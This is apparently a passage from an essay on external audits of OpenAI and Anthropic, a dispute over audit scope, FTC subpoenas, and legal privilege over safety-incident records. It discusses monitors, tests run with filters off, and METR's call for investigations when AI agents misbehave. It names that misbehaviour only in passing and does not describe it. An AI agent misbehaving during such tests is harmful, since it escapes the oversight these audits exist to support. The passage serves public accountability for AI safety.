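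Employees may have their own reasons for saying little to an outside assessor. Zvi notes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR review, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, colleagues could easily conclude that keeping quiet is safer.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of reducing the audit's scope to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which included transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI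 refused, so it is hard to say who is right. A written list of requests and answers, like the one Transluce plans to publish, would resolve much of the dispute.

As a check on the approval of hazardous tests, these assessments are limited more by their subject than by their terms. Zvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is responsible for checking whether the company follows its own safety practices. They will study models, evaluations and monitors, and could complete that work without asking who authorised a test with the filters off.

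Anthropic's exclusion of privileged information would do little harm if it covered only lawyers' advice. But if Anthropic ran its incident inquiries and test approvals through its legal department and treated the resulting files as privileged, METR could have the same access as an employee to almost everything except the records of how the company made its decisions.

### The federal subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand a company's records without its consent. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, as part of an investigation that began that summer into possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

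Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The agency said people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need a law about AI testing. It could compare what a company told the public about its safeguards with what its staff wrote at the time. It can also ask executives under oath who approved a test, since none of the published reports includes that information.

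A company can still withhold privileged documents, but the FTC's rules require it to list them with their dates, authors, recipients and types. If the list included no communication with a lawyer about the July evaluation dated before the run began, that would suggest nobody had sought legal advice in writing.

The public may see very little of this, because material that the FTC obtains by compulsion is largely exempt from public records requests. More could come out in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as blaming an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. To prove a claim about OpenAI's culture, the state will need internal messages as well as transcripts, and the company's lawyers will probably contest some of them.

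### Which records a company can share

The case for privilege is strongest in the first days after an incident, when people need to discuss what they might have done wrong. If plaintiffs could obtain every such conversation, employees would say less and the company would learn less. This argument justifies protecting conversations with lawyers, but not withholding records of what the model did or what staff wrote before they contacted a lawyer.

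Aviation accident investigations in the US protect candour without keeping the findings secret. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports, but the law bars plaintiffs from using the board's conclusions, though not the facts, as evidence in a suit for damages. AI has no comparable investigator. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent root-cause investigations when AI agents misbehave, and Congress could apply a similar rule to those investigations.

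Companies need not wait for this, because most of the records an outsider wants are not legal advice:

- **Transcripts, prompts and network settings.** The company creates these in the ordinary course of testing. It may have to remove passwords, personal data and details that would help an attacker, but those are security reasons and it should label them as such.
- **Approvals.** A form can show who approved the test, when, which safeguards were off and what conditions applied. It can also state that a lawyer reviewed the plan on a certain date, with the advice itself in a separate document.
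- **Alerts and responses.** An alert log and the on-call staff's messages record what people knew while they could still stop the run. They usually predate any lawyer's involvement.
- **Lawyers' memos and interview notes.** These are what privilege is for, and a company can reasonably keep them. Showing them to METR might also waive the protection and open them to plaintiffs.

A company that defends itself by saying its lawyers cleared a test generally waives privilege over that advice. The approval file that Cohen and colleagues recommend should therefore explain why the test was safe enough without relying on the lawyers' conclusion.

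OpenAI could do this now for its July tests by releasing the request for the evaluation, the on-call staff's advice of 27 June and the message that allowed testing to resume on 7 July, with job titles in place of names. All three would date from before the company knew about the break-in, and privilege would not cover them unless a lawyer wrote them or they discuss legal advice.
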